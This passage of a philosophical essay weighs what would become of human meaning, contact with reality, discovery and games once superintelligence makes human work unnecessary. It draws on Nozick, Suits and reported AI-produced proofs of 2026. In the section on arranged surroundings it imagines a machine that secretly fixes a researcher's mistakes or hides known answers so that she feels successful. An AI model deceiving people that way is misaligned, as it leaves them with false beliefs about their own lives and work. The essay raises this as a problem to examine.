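Smuts points out that counterfactual theories of causation have the same problem. If a second gunman had been waiting to shoot President Kennedy in case Lee Harvey Oswald didn't, such a theory would imply that Oswald did not cause Kennedy's death. Smuts also supposes that without Hitler another Nazi would have risen to power and killed just as many people, and that Hitler once gave a hot meal to a hungry child. The only difference Hitler made would then be the meal, and his life would count as meaningful, which is absurd.

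These cases are strong evidence that being replaceable does not cancel what somebody has done. The doctor who treated her patients before anyone had built the machine, or without knowing about it, still saved 90 people. But people also reasonably care about their counterfactual contribution. Wolf thinks that a medical student who wants to make the world better has reason to avoid dermatology and go where doctors are scarce. Smuts himself imagines the angel showing George Bailey a town that would have been happier without him, and agrees that George would be devastated, partly because he loves the people in it. George would learn that nobody needed him. It seems that the meaning of what a person has done depends on her gross contribution, while being needed is a further good that depends on her counterfactual contribution.

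Superintelligence would remove the good of being needed from most work. It would also make gross contributions much harder to come by, since a decent doctor would not insist on treating patients if five more of them would die as a result. But this second effect arises only where the machine is better and the difference matters. If the machine would save just as many people as the doctor, she could carry on and harm nobody. Nor does anyone die because a painting is slightly worse than the machine's. Wolf says that if the Dutch painter Gerrit Dou had become a chemist, other paintings would have pleased and taught people just as much. She still thinks it would have been a great shame, because his paintings are good whether or not anyone would have been worse off without them. If she is right, anyone who painted as well as Dou in a post-instrumental world would still have made something good,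 even if nobody would have been worse off without it.

In *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"*, Bramble thinks Wolf gives up too quickly on the idea that such works make people better off. He says almost every great work has some admirers who love it more than anything they would have come across instead, as he loves Joanna Newsom's songs. This reply would be weaker after superintelligence, because a machine that knew his tastes might write songs he loved more. He also argues that great works benefit people in different ways, so a reader who never reads *Barchester Towers* misses something that *Middlemarch* cannot give her, even if she gains as much overall.

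### Friends and parents

Bramble's point about novels is more convincing when applied to people. Suppose a machine could visit Wolf's brother in hospital and be better company than she is, wittier and never tired. If the only point of her visit were to cheer him up, she would make things worse by going in its place. But he presumably also wants to see his sister, and a machine cannot give him that. Even on the counterfactual reading, she makes a positive contribution, provided that her brother's good includes his relationship with her. So a person whom somebody loves could have a meaningful life on almost any of these theories, including Stevenson's.

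Much of what people do for those they love is practical, though, and a machine could carry the sofa and sew better butterfly wings. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?* quotes the philosopher Paula Boddington, who imagines a machine writing a better love letter to your beloved than you can. A love letter is a poor example of something a machine could take over, because the reader cares who wrote it and whether they meant it. Carrying a sofa is a better example. A friend who no longer needs your help still has reason to want your company, but you have lost an ordinary way of showing that you care. Personal ties do not protect the doctor from being replaced either, because most patients want a good doctor and do not mind which one. The same is true of most people whom strangers now serve.

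Parents are an intermediate case, and Bostrom's claim that they would harm their children by doing some of the parenting themselves is harder to answer. In Lederman's telling, the robot would teach your child to read better than you could and would never lose patience, so if you would sometimes snap at the child, getting in the way would be selfish. Parents face the same problem as the doctor, since a loving parent acts for the child's good and so seems to have a loving reason to step aside. The argument works only if everything good a child gets from being brought up by its parents could come equally well from someone else, which is much more plausible for reading lessons than for a whole childhood.

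Lederman doubts Bostrom's conclusion for another reason. The daily needs that parents meet are mostly small, unlike the need for a cure for a fatal disease, and he thinks the value people get from helping each other might well outweigh the advantage of having a robot do it better. This is plausible when the harm is an impatient word at bedtime, but not when the child's health is at risk, because a parent's sense of purpose could hardly justify that. Bostrom's argument is also only about who should do the tasks. Even if he is right, a father who left the reading lessons and night feeds to a machine would still be the only one who could come to his daughter's school play as her father.

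## Contact with reality: the experience machine and lives arranged by machines

The daughter wants her father to be at the school play, not just to believe he was there. Suppose a machine put a perfect likeness of him in the third row and she went home just as happy. Most people would say she had missed something, even though watching a play takes no excellence and meets no practical need. Nozick held that it matters to do things and not only to have the experience of doing them, and he called what she missed contact with reality. If he was right, someone who rejects perfectionism and does not care about being needed may still have a reason to accept step 1 of the argument.

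### Nozick's three machines

*The Experience Machine*, a passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a tank in which scientists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences from a large library two years at a time, coming out briefly to make each new choice, and while in the tank she believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her outside.

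If nothing matters except how life feels from the inside, a person ought to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and gave three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only for that reason. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether somebody who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. Third, the machine confines them to a world no deeper than the one its makers could construct.

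He then imagined further machines to supply what the tank lacked. A transformation machine would turn the user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, so long as she remained herself. Nozick thought it obvious that nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then climb into the tank. She might also want to make a difference to the world. The result machine that Smuts discusses would do this for her, and would add to any joint activity what she would have contributed. Nozick still thought something was missing. He gave no detailed argument, but said that the most disturbing thing about these machines is that they live people's lives for them, and that perhaps people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

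Nozick returned to the subject in *The Examined Life* (1989), with a version in which the user enters the tank for the rest of her life and forgets having done so, while friendly beings from another galaxy look after everybody. He added that parents would not wish their child a life of great satisfaction based on deceptions he never detected, with critics who laughed at his paintings behind his back and a family that secretly detested him. He argued that contact with reality involves more than true beliefs, because people also want to explore reality, respond to it, alter it and create something new in it. He held that this contact is valuable whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is valuable. He did not object to a short spell in the tank, which he thought might be instructive or harmlessly pleasant.

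The result machine is the closest match to a superintelligence that does what we ask. The biologist who got her answer by lunchtime is awake rather than in a tank, and her patients really do recover, but she knows that the machine did the part that would have been hers.

Superintelligence differs from Nozick's result machine, which produces only what its user would have produced. If the doctor with the infected patients used the machine, it would save only as many as she could have saved herself. A superintelligence would save more whichever doctor asked, and would probably act without being asked. Its user would therefore make almost no difference, whereas the result machine's user makes a difference in proportion to her talents. Anyone who shares Nozick's unease about the result machine has more reason to be uneasy about superintelligence. But more patients survive with the superintelligence,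 and Nozick does not explain how to weigh contact with reality against such a gain.

### Simulation, delivery and arrangement

Machines could run a person's life in at least three ways, which do different things to her contact with reality.

In a full simulation, the biologist believes she is discovering why the cells stop dividing, but there are no cells, patients or colleagues. Most of her beliefs about her own life are false, and nothing she does changes anything outside the tank. If the machine also plays her a sequence that somebody wrote in advance, she does not make her own choices either. She has lost almost every kind of contact with reality that Nozick listed.

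When a machine gives her real results, she keeps much more of her contact with reality. The cure exists and her beliefs about it are true. She can explore the cells with better instruments than she ever had, and respond to what she sees with curiosity or relief. But she loses the part of contact that involves changing the world and creating something new in it, at least in the fields where she lets the machine do the work.

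Arranged surroundings are harder to judge. Suppose the machine leaves the research to her but picks a problem just within her reach, keeps interruptions away and makes sure the samples arrive on time. She still does the experiments herself, on real cells. A good teacher does as much for a student, and nobody thinks a student loses touch with reality because the teacher chose the exercise. The trouble starts if the machine also guarantees her success by silently correcting her mistakes. Hurka's theory implies that this spoils the achievement, and it also leaves her with a false belief about what her success shows about her. The same is true if the machine has had the answer all along and hides it so that she can have the thrill of being first. She is then in much the same position as Nozick's deceived artist, who made real paintings that people only pretended to admire.

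If she knows about the arrangement, she is not deceived, but she has to decide whether a problem that a machine set for her benefit is worth solving. A similar doubt applies to jobs that survive only because of regulation and to the "virtual utopia" of games that the philosopher John Danaher has proposed. Designers who wanted people to flourish might therefore prefer a machine that arranged things secretly, since knowing would spoil the effect. People could then be cut off from reality even if nobody ever entered an experience machine.

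### Virtual things and deeds

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers argues that life in a virtual world need not be second-rate. Ober and Tasioulas, in *Work, Play, Reality*, quote his claim in *Reality+* (2022) that "virtual realities have comparable value to nonvirtual realities". On his view, a virtual object is a real object made of data in a computer, with real effects on other virtual objects and on its users. Someone who knows she is in a virtual world need not have any illusions about her surroundings.

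The case is more persuasive about what people do. Friends who meet in a virtual room really talk to each other, someone who breaks a promise made there has really broken a promise, and a player who wins at chess on a virtual board has really won. Nozick's tank is different because the experiences in its library are fixed beforehand, and Nozick thought a person inside it would make no choices. He thought a tank that gave everyone the same coordinated illusion would be less objectionable, but still objectionable. A virtual world whose users knew where they were, met real people and chose what to do would escape most of his complaints.

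A virtual meal does not feed anyone, and a virtual cure does not make real patients well. This is now a strong reason to prefer medicine to a simulation of it, but it would be a weak one in a post-instrumental world, because the patients would already be well. Superintelligence would therefore strengthen Chalmers's position by removing the main advantage of real work over virtual work.

Ober and Tasioulas reply that human beings have a biological form adapted to the natural world, and that work confronts them with a reality that exists independently of them, which a world synthesised by human beings does not. They quote the philosopher David Wiggins, who thinks people come to understand the realities they inhabit by struggling with them. A farmer learns about soil partly by failing to get the results he wants from it. This is a good objection to a virtual world that conforms to its user's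 wishes. But a designer could make virtual soil just as hard to work, and if it behaved exactly like real soil, the farmer would learn some true things about soil. The objection is strongest against invented worlds with their own laws, where a lifetime of struggle would teach someone a lot about the designer's choices and little about nature, though they would still have the satisfaction of mastering something difficult.

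### What people choose when researchers ask them

Nozick relied on readers sharing his reluctance to plug in, and most do. When Dan Weijers tested the 1974 scenario for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), only 16 per cent of his 79 participants would plug in, according to Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a shorter version in 2018, and 29 per cent would plug in, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

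However, people may refuse to plug in for reasons unrelated to reality, such as status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard published a test that reversed the choice. Participants imagined being told that their whole life so far had been a computer program, and being asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, they were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. One group was told nothing about their real life, another that they were in a maximum security prison, and another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In the first group 54 per cent chose to unplug, compared with 13 per cent in the prison group and 50 per cent in the Monaco group. Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between the first group and the Monaco group is one person. The Encyclopedia reports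 only the prison result, which exaggerates the effect of reversing the choice, since people have other reasons for avoiding prison.

Weijers objected that De Brigard had only reversed the bias, because De Brigard's scenarios make the machine the status quo. Weijers wrote a new scenario about a stranger called Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. Weijers asked participants which life would be best for Boris from then on, ignoring the effects on his family and everyone else.

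Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, then tested whether people want to stay in reality because of the people in it. He asked American adults whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them enhanced versions of their friends and relatives. He made a second group the same offer but told them that their real friends and relatives had all gone into machines of their own, so they would never see them again whether or not they accepted.

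| Researcher | Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug in, as Nozick described it in 1974 | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or return to an unknown real life | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or return to prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or return to wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
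| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure in both lives | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers | Plug in, with friends and family still in reality | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | Plug in, with friends and family already in machines | 101 | 68% |

Taking friends and family out of reality raised acceptance of the experience machine by 26 points, more than any other change Weijers reports. This is reassuring about superintelligence, because friends and family would still be there in a post-instrumental world. Weijers also found that participants who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed in the past week, were more willing to plug in. He described these tests as "fishing", because he had tested many characteristics without correcting for their number.

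When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill is more familiar than a lifetime in a tank. It also changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world, so those who took it would still deal with real friends and real work. For this reason the Encyclopedia treats it as a different choice, between pleasure and having feelings that fit the situation. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Kimberly Inglis asked participants about a future in which every sentient being was plugged into a machine that gave it pure pleasure and no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future to aim for. This future is close to the permanent bliss that hedonists would accept from a superintelligence, though some participants may have imagined the bliss as boring or squalid.

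### What status quo bias shows about Nozick's argument

In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the argument that these experiments threaten. Most reasonable people, when told to ignore their duties to others, prefer reality to the machine. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Nozick's conclusion requires a further premise, that things matter to people in this way because they are valuable. Status quo bias could also explain the preference, since people who refuse to plug in might just be refusing a change.

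Status quo bias is only a partial explanation. In Weijers's own breakdown, removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised acceptance of the machine by 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and making neither life the status quo added another 12. After all three changes, 45 per cent still wanted the stranger, Boris, to have the real life, though he would enjoy it far less. The bias alone cannot explain De Brigard's results either. The machine was the status quo for all three of his groups, but 87 per cent chose to stay in it when the alternative was prison and only 50 per cent when it was Monaco.

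Rowland argues that people can value reality and still choose the machine when it offers much more pleasure. To test this, he made Boris's two possible lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants chose the real one. The Encyclopedia objects that he gave them no way to answer that the lives were equally good, and that even someone nearly certain that hedonism is true should choose reality if they lose no happiness by doing so. Rowland can answer the first point, since he asked for explanations and only one of the 73 said it made no difference, but he has no such answer to the second. His study is good evidence that people care about reality, but it does not measure how much.

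De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, appeals again to the reversed scenario and adds the example of people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. The experiments support a weaker claim than his title. They undermine Nozick's suggestion that nearly everyone would turn down a lifetime of bliss for the sake of reality, but reality could still have some value that enough pleasure can outweigh. A value of that size would support step 1 but would do little to show a net loss.

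The surveys also provide little evidence about the most relevant kind of machine, one that achieves real things for people. Participants compared real lives with simulated ones, and nobody had to choose between curing a disease and having a machine really cure it. The results therefore do not show whether people value changing the world themselves or only living in the real one. Even the judgement that real lives are better may depend on how useful people's actions in them are. The philosopher Roger Crisp compared a person who writes a great novel and makes important discoveries with another who has identical experiences in a machine. Most people think the first life is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that this is because the first person contributes something to the world, which is a moral consideration and does not affect whose life goes better. If they are right,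 the preference should weaken in a post-instrumental world, where a person's novels and discoveries would contribute very little.

One could apply De Brigard's test to superintelligence by imagining people who grew up with it and are offered the chance to switch the machines off. Diseases would return, and human work would be useful again. Probably few parents would accept. Status quo bias might explain their refusal too, but then it might also explain why some people today would refuse to switch the machines on.

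## Discovery and understanding when machines prove the theorems

The biologist wanted to be the first to know why the cells stop dividing. She expected that she would also get the truth itself, the treatments that would follow from it, and an understanding of why the cells behave as they do. When the machine answers her question by lunchtime, it supplies the truth and the treatments. It will also explain the mechanism for as long as she cares to listen, but she can no longer be the first to know.

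Researchers rarely had to choose between these goods, because whoever found a proof or a mechanism usually understood it and got the credit. The goods are now most separate in mathematics, where computers can both find and check proofs, so a theorem can be certain and useful even if no human can explain why it is true.

### Being first

Lederman compares discoveries with unexplored land as part of an argument that people could permanently lose the good of discovery. The argument assumes that being the first to find out something worthwhile is good in itself, and that fast enough machines would reach every worthwhile truth before people did. Lives devoted to discovery would then no longer be possible. Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, makes a stronger claim in Compact. He argues that each problem AI solves leaves people with one fewer to excel at, and that even the person who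 typed the prompt has lost the chance. He expects more science with few or no scientists, and thinks people always wanted the scientists as well as the science.

The comparison with land is imperfect because theorems never run out. But that is little help if a machine can reach any interesting question sooner, since people need open problems that matter and that they can solve. Unimportant discoveries will always be plentiful. Anyone who multiplies two random hundred-digit numbers is almost certainly the first to know the product, but nobody would think this made her life better. Being first therefore seems to add nothing by itself, so the argument needs the narrower claim that being first adds value when the truth already matters.

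Lederman grew up believing something like this but now rejects it because of a thought experiment about Alexander Fleming, whose discovery of penicillin saved thousands and perhaps millions of lives. Lederman says that if we learned an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because Fleming eliminated a great deal of human suffering and the alien did not. He therefore thinks discoveries matter only for what they bring about.

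The example makes it hard to believe that being first in the history of the universe is worth anything, but it does less to show that being first among people who can talk to each other is worthless. Fleming still worked penicillin out for himself, was the first human to do so, and had patients who needed it. A superintelligence would be more like an alien who had moved in next door. Suppose the alien had sent Fleming full instructions in 1927. He could have saved the same lives by following them, and on Lederman's view he would have lost at most some joy and some understanding. Many people would say he had also lost the discovery. But they may be responding to the fact that he did not work it out himself, which on a theory like Bradford's would be a loss of achievement with or without the alien.

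Captain Scott, another of Lederman's examples, comes closer to a pure loss of priority. He reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and he and his men had hauled their own sledges much of the way. His journey was at least as hard as Amundsen's, but it ended "without the reward of priority", and this devastated him. His despair shows how much he cared about being first. It is weaker evidence that being first is good in itself, because he had also lost a race and the fame of winning it.

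### What a proof is for

Lederman thinks human understanding is one of the results that make a discovery worth having. The mathematician William Thurston gave it a larger role in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was only part of the answer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and did not seriously doubt that it was.

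As a young man, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that within a few years mathematicians were advising students to avoid the subject because he was cleaning it out. But he thought many interesting questions remained. He came to believe that he had given people answers when they wanted understanding, in papers that newcomers found hard to get into. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into passing on his way of thinking, and many other people proved theorems there. If he was right, people can abandon a field while much remains to be discovered, and good explanations can help keep them in it.

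The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, has written that mechanizing thought "will alter our understanding of what mathematics is". Lederman reads him as suggesting that mathematicians might come to care less about getting answers and more about human understanding, the artistry of a proof or the special certainty it gives. Lederman agrees in part. He thinks that understanding how penicillin works may matter mainly for what it lets people do, but that understanding mathematics, or the nature of our own existence, is plausibly good in its own right, even if someone or something else got there first. This does not console him much, because he was trained to produce knowledge and grew up in a culture that rewarded being first.

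### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results, from roughly 4,000 problems given to the model, so OpenAI was claiming at least partial success on about 9 per cent of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that claimed full solutions made up 63 per cent of the families and solutions to special cases another 27 per cent.

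By 8 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised more than a dozen. It said it had translated 300 main results from the remaining 719 into Lean, as Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a machine can write a proof in steps small enough for a computer to check. OpenAI's figure is about 42 per cent of the manuscripts, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs at about a third. On either count most of the batch had no such check, and OpenAI admitted that unchecked proofs might contain errors. Even a checked proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, and Leech and colleagues pointed out on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that these statements matched the original problems.

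People have taken much longer to absorb the results than machines took to produce them. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes the experience of Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already on sale, found a first proof of a conjecture on 27 September, and Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting it. Kogler learned that OpenAI had published a proof of the same conjecture, and posted his own paper four hours later. He says his is much better. Although OpenAI published first and a machine had found the original proof, on Thurston's view Kogler had done a large part of what mathematicians are for.

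Others recognised their own work in the results. Roman Sauer, who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometrical object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He and a colleague had used it in one paper, which a third mathematician extended in another. Sauer was stunned to find the trick and both papers used in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. He could see the point of those solutions quickly because he had spent years with the idea behind them, but few readers would have been so well prepared for most of the 719.

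Some of the complaints since then are about priority. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says the release has undermined the research programmes of young mathematicians, whose credit depends on publishing first. He is not neutral, because he accuses OpenAI of taking up a problem only after it learned of his own work on it, which the company denies. But even a manuscript that turns out to be wrong causes difficulty, because until the error is found a young researcher cannot tell whether her problem is still open.

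Other complaints are about understanding. In September, more than twenty Fields medallists signed a declaration warning about solutions that have no connection with human understanding, and over 8,000 people have since supported it. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised the AI companies for flooding the field with papers that are "almost impenetrable to human minds", in the words of Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Even so, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints on the main public server acknowledged the use of AI in August, up from 4 per cent in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution.

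### A proof that nobody has understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, specifies where the zeta function equals zero and implies that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code.

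A day later the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools found that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

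The Riemann hypothesis is now about as certain as anything in mathematics, and the experts who built and compared the checking programs have good reason to trust them. Number theorists know what the theorem says, but much less is known about why it is true. Alpöge knows the plan of the proof, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers, using a technique from calculus that fails for the whole numbers themselves. Alpöge says that he found a substitute for the technique, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. He took his account of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He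 intends to learn the argument and write it up properly. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, has said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge was right to be careful about the summary. In September OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. In October Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team showed that the paper and the proof do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, but anyone who worked through the paper would have learned an argument the computer had not checked.

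Mathematicians had separated certainty from understanding before, but usually they had understanding without certainty. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument had early problems and grew to more than 500 pages, so for years he understood a proof that others could not be sure of, until a formal check confirmed it in November 2026. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, fills tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine says no human had fully understood it by the time a company formalised it that autumn. But people wrote those pages, and presumably each part made sense to its writer, whereas parts of the Riemann proof may never have made sense to any person.

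A much smaller theorem shows what a reader gains by working through a proof. Suppose a reliable machine tells a woman that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², so that the first hundred add up to 10,000. She can use this without knowing why it holds. Then she draws a square of *n* by *n* dots and adds a new row, a new column and a dot in the corner between them. That takes *n* + *n* + 1 dots, which is the next odd number, and makes a square of side *n* + 1. She can now see that the sum is always a square because each odd number, added in order, turns one square into the next.

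She can now do things she couldn't do when she knew only the fact. Asked for the sum of the odd numbers from 21 to 39, she pictures a 20 by 20 square with a 10 by 10 square cut out, and answers 400 − 100 = 300. She can also guess that wrapping layers around a cube will give a similar rule, and find that 1 + 7 + 19 = 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3. Greek mathematicians used the same picture more than two thousand years ago, but that doesn't make any of this less valuable to her.

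Checking every line of a proof is not enough to give a reader this kind of grasp. At ten seconds a line for eight hours a day, she would need about sixteen years to check Alpöge's code, and she might still not see why the chain of transformations works. She would also need something that plays the part of the picture of the square. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, calls the work of finding it digestion, by which he means absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context.

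David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, reports Tao's idea in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) and makes the stronger claim that mathematics loses its value if nobody knows why it is true, because then nobody can apply it. The Riemann proof is a counterexample. Mathematicians have proved large parts of number theory on the condition that a generalised version of the hypothesis holds, and Alpöge says his method proves that version too. If it does, those results now hold without the condition, although nobody yet understands why. Manderscheid's better example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI scanners build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors needed a deep understanding of several fields and had to ask the right question. But a superintelligence could ask that question too, so this reason for wanting people to understand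 mathematics would no longer apply in a post-instrumental world. Any value human understanding kept there would have to be largely final value.

### Understanding at second hand

A person can know a fact on somebody else's authority, but nobody can understand a proof that way. A teacher could have drawn the picture for the woman with the dots, but she would still have had to see for herself that the new row and column make the next odd number. In that sense all understanding is first-hand, even when the proof is old or a machine found it. Lederman makes a similar point with a line from the Buddhist Pali Canon, which says that people turn away from suffering when they see with wisdom that all conditioned things are impermanent. They do not have to be the first to understand this.

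Students and amateurs gain understanding without making new discoveries, since almost everything they learn is something others already knew. So if understanding is the main good in research, a superintelligence need not take much of that good away from biologists.

Tao has raised a difficulty for this comfortable view. He compares a solved problem to a film whose ending somebody has given away, and says that people cannot explore a problem as richly once they know a solution exists. Conti goes further and thinks that devotion to a subject grows only through a long struggle that AI will end. He overstates this, because students still struggle with solved problems when they do exercises without looking up the answers. But they know that each exercise has an answer, whereas a researcher with an open problem has to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and may spend years finding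 out why promising ideas fail. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, nobody can seriously look for a counterexample to it, even if they never read the code.

Tao describes one way of coming to understand something, and it depends on nobody having the answer. Its loss would matter, though less than the loss of understanding altogether. A generous superintelligence could preserve some of it by withholding the answers to problems that people wanted to work on unaided. Unlike the machine that secretly arranged the biologist's discoveries, it would not be deceiving them, because they would have asked it not to tell them. But the arrangement would be fragile, because one person could ask for the answer and publish it, which would spoil the problem for everyone else.

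### When machine results outrun their readers

Machines could produce more mathematics than people can understand. Kogler and his colleague spent ten days on one proof. At that pace, digesting all 372 families of results would take a single mathematician about thirty working years, but six hundred mathematicians could do it in less than three weeks. The profession could manage that if it wanted to, though the next batch may be far larger. It would be no tragedy if much of it went unread. No mathematician could read all the mathematics published before 2026 either, and the value of what she understood did not depend on keeping up with the rest. Whether enough people would keep making the effort once machines could prove theorems without them is a question about skills and incentives.

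Machines could also produce proofs that are too hard for anyone to understand. The impenetrable papers of 2026 are poor evidence that superintelligence would do so, because a superintelligence would by definition explain things better than the best human teachers. Manderscheid calls AI's present mathematical writing "quite primitive", and OpenAI has promised clearer papers and money for workshops on understanding the major results. But no teacher can explain a proof more simply than the mathematics allows. Logicians have shown that some short statements have no short proof, and for some important theorems even a perfect teacher might find nothing like the picture of the square. People would know that such a theorem was true and could use it, but they wouldn't understand why it was true. They would hardly have lost that understanding because of the machine, since without the machine they would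 probably not have had the proof either.

Lederman's deepest fear is that incomprehensible machines would take away his feeling of belonging to a joint human effort to find things out. He cannot follow every detail of the best work in mathematics or physics, but he follows enough to have that feeling now, and he expects to lose it. He quotes Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, who is afraid that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us "as we are to cockroaches". A person could understand a great deal of old mathematics and still feel shut out in this way. But most people have never been able to follow research in number theory, so they were already close to the position Lederman dreads, although they could at least assume that somebody understood it.

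## Games and chosen challenges as a replacement

Several philosophers think people in a post-instrumental world could fill their lives with challenges they set themselves, which would never run out because people could always make more. A mathematician could ask a superintelligence not to tell her a proof so that she can look for one herself, just as golfers choose to hit the ball instead of carrying it to the hole. If these philosophers are right, superintelligence would remove much less striving from human life than step 2 of the argument implies, though it would still end most of the need to strive.

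### What makes something a game

In *The Grasshopper*, a philosophical dialogue first published in 1978, Suits (2014) defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". He thought that three features together define games, whereas Ludwig Wittgenstein had held that no single feature is common to all of them. Hurka explains the three features using golf in *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006).

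Players have a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game. A golfer wants a ball to go into a hole. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in, but has to hit it with clubs from wherever it lies. She can still be efficient within the rules by taking as few strokes as possible. Players accept the rules because without them there would be no game to play. Suits calls this the lusory attitude, and it distinguishes the golfer from a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine.

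Winning at golf means getting the ball into the hole under the rules, so a golfer who drops it in by hand has not won. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes Suits as saying that a player can cheat to get the pot, but that his goal is then to gain money rather than to win the game.

The definition covers many activities that people don't usually call games. Suits thought Edmund Hillary climbed Everest as efficiently as he could, but would have refused a lift or a helicopter because he wanted to climb the mountain, not just reach the top. A lumberjack who fells trees for a sawmill is working, but he is playing if he swings his axe the same way in a contest at the woodcutters' picnic.

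### The Grasshopper's utopia

In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper sings all summer and has to beg the ants for food in winter. Suits makes the Grasshopper a philosopher who would rather die than work. The Grasshopper argues that work cannot be the point of life, because sensible people give up leisure only to get something they need more, and want to do so as seldom as possible. He also thinks technology may one day end the need to work to survive the winter.

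*Homo Ludens*, Kontos's (1981) review of the book, goes through its argument about what people would do in utopia, where machines do all the work and people have also solved their problems with each other. The Grasshopper rules out one activity after another, including government, science, art and even friendship, arguing that each depends on some lack that utopia has removed, until only games are left. His disciple Skepticus objects that scientists value the search at least as much as the knowledge, and compares them to Alexander the Great, who despaired when he had no more worlds to conquer.

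The Grasshopper agrees that people could take up any of their old occupations again. A bored man might turn to carpentry, though machines supply houses on demand. Another might investigate a question whose answer is already in the computers' memory, like someone doing today's crossword knowing that the solution will appear tomorrow. But the Grasshopper insists both men would be playing games, just as golfers do. Alexander could have given everything back and started again, as chess players set up the pieces for another game. He did not, which suggests he wanted to have the world and cared little about conquering it. Once people strive again, they have victories and defeats to share and make art about, so friendship and art return.

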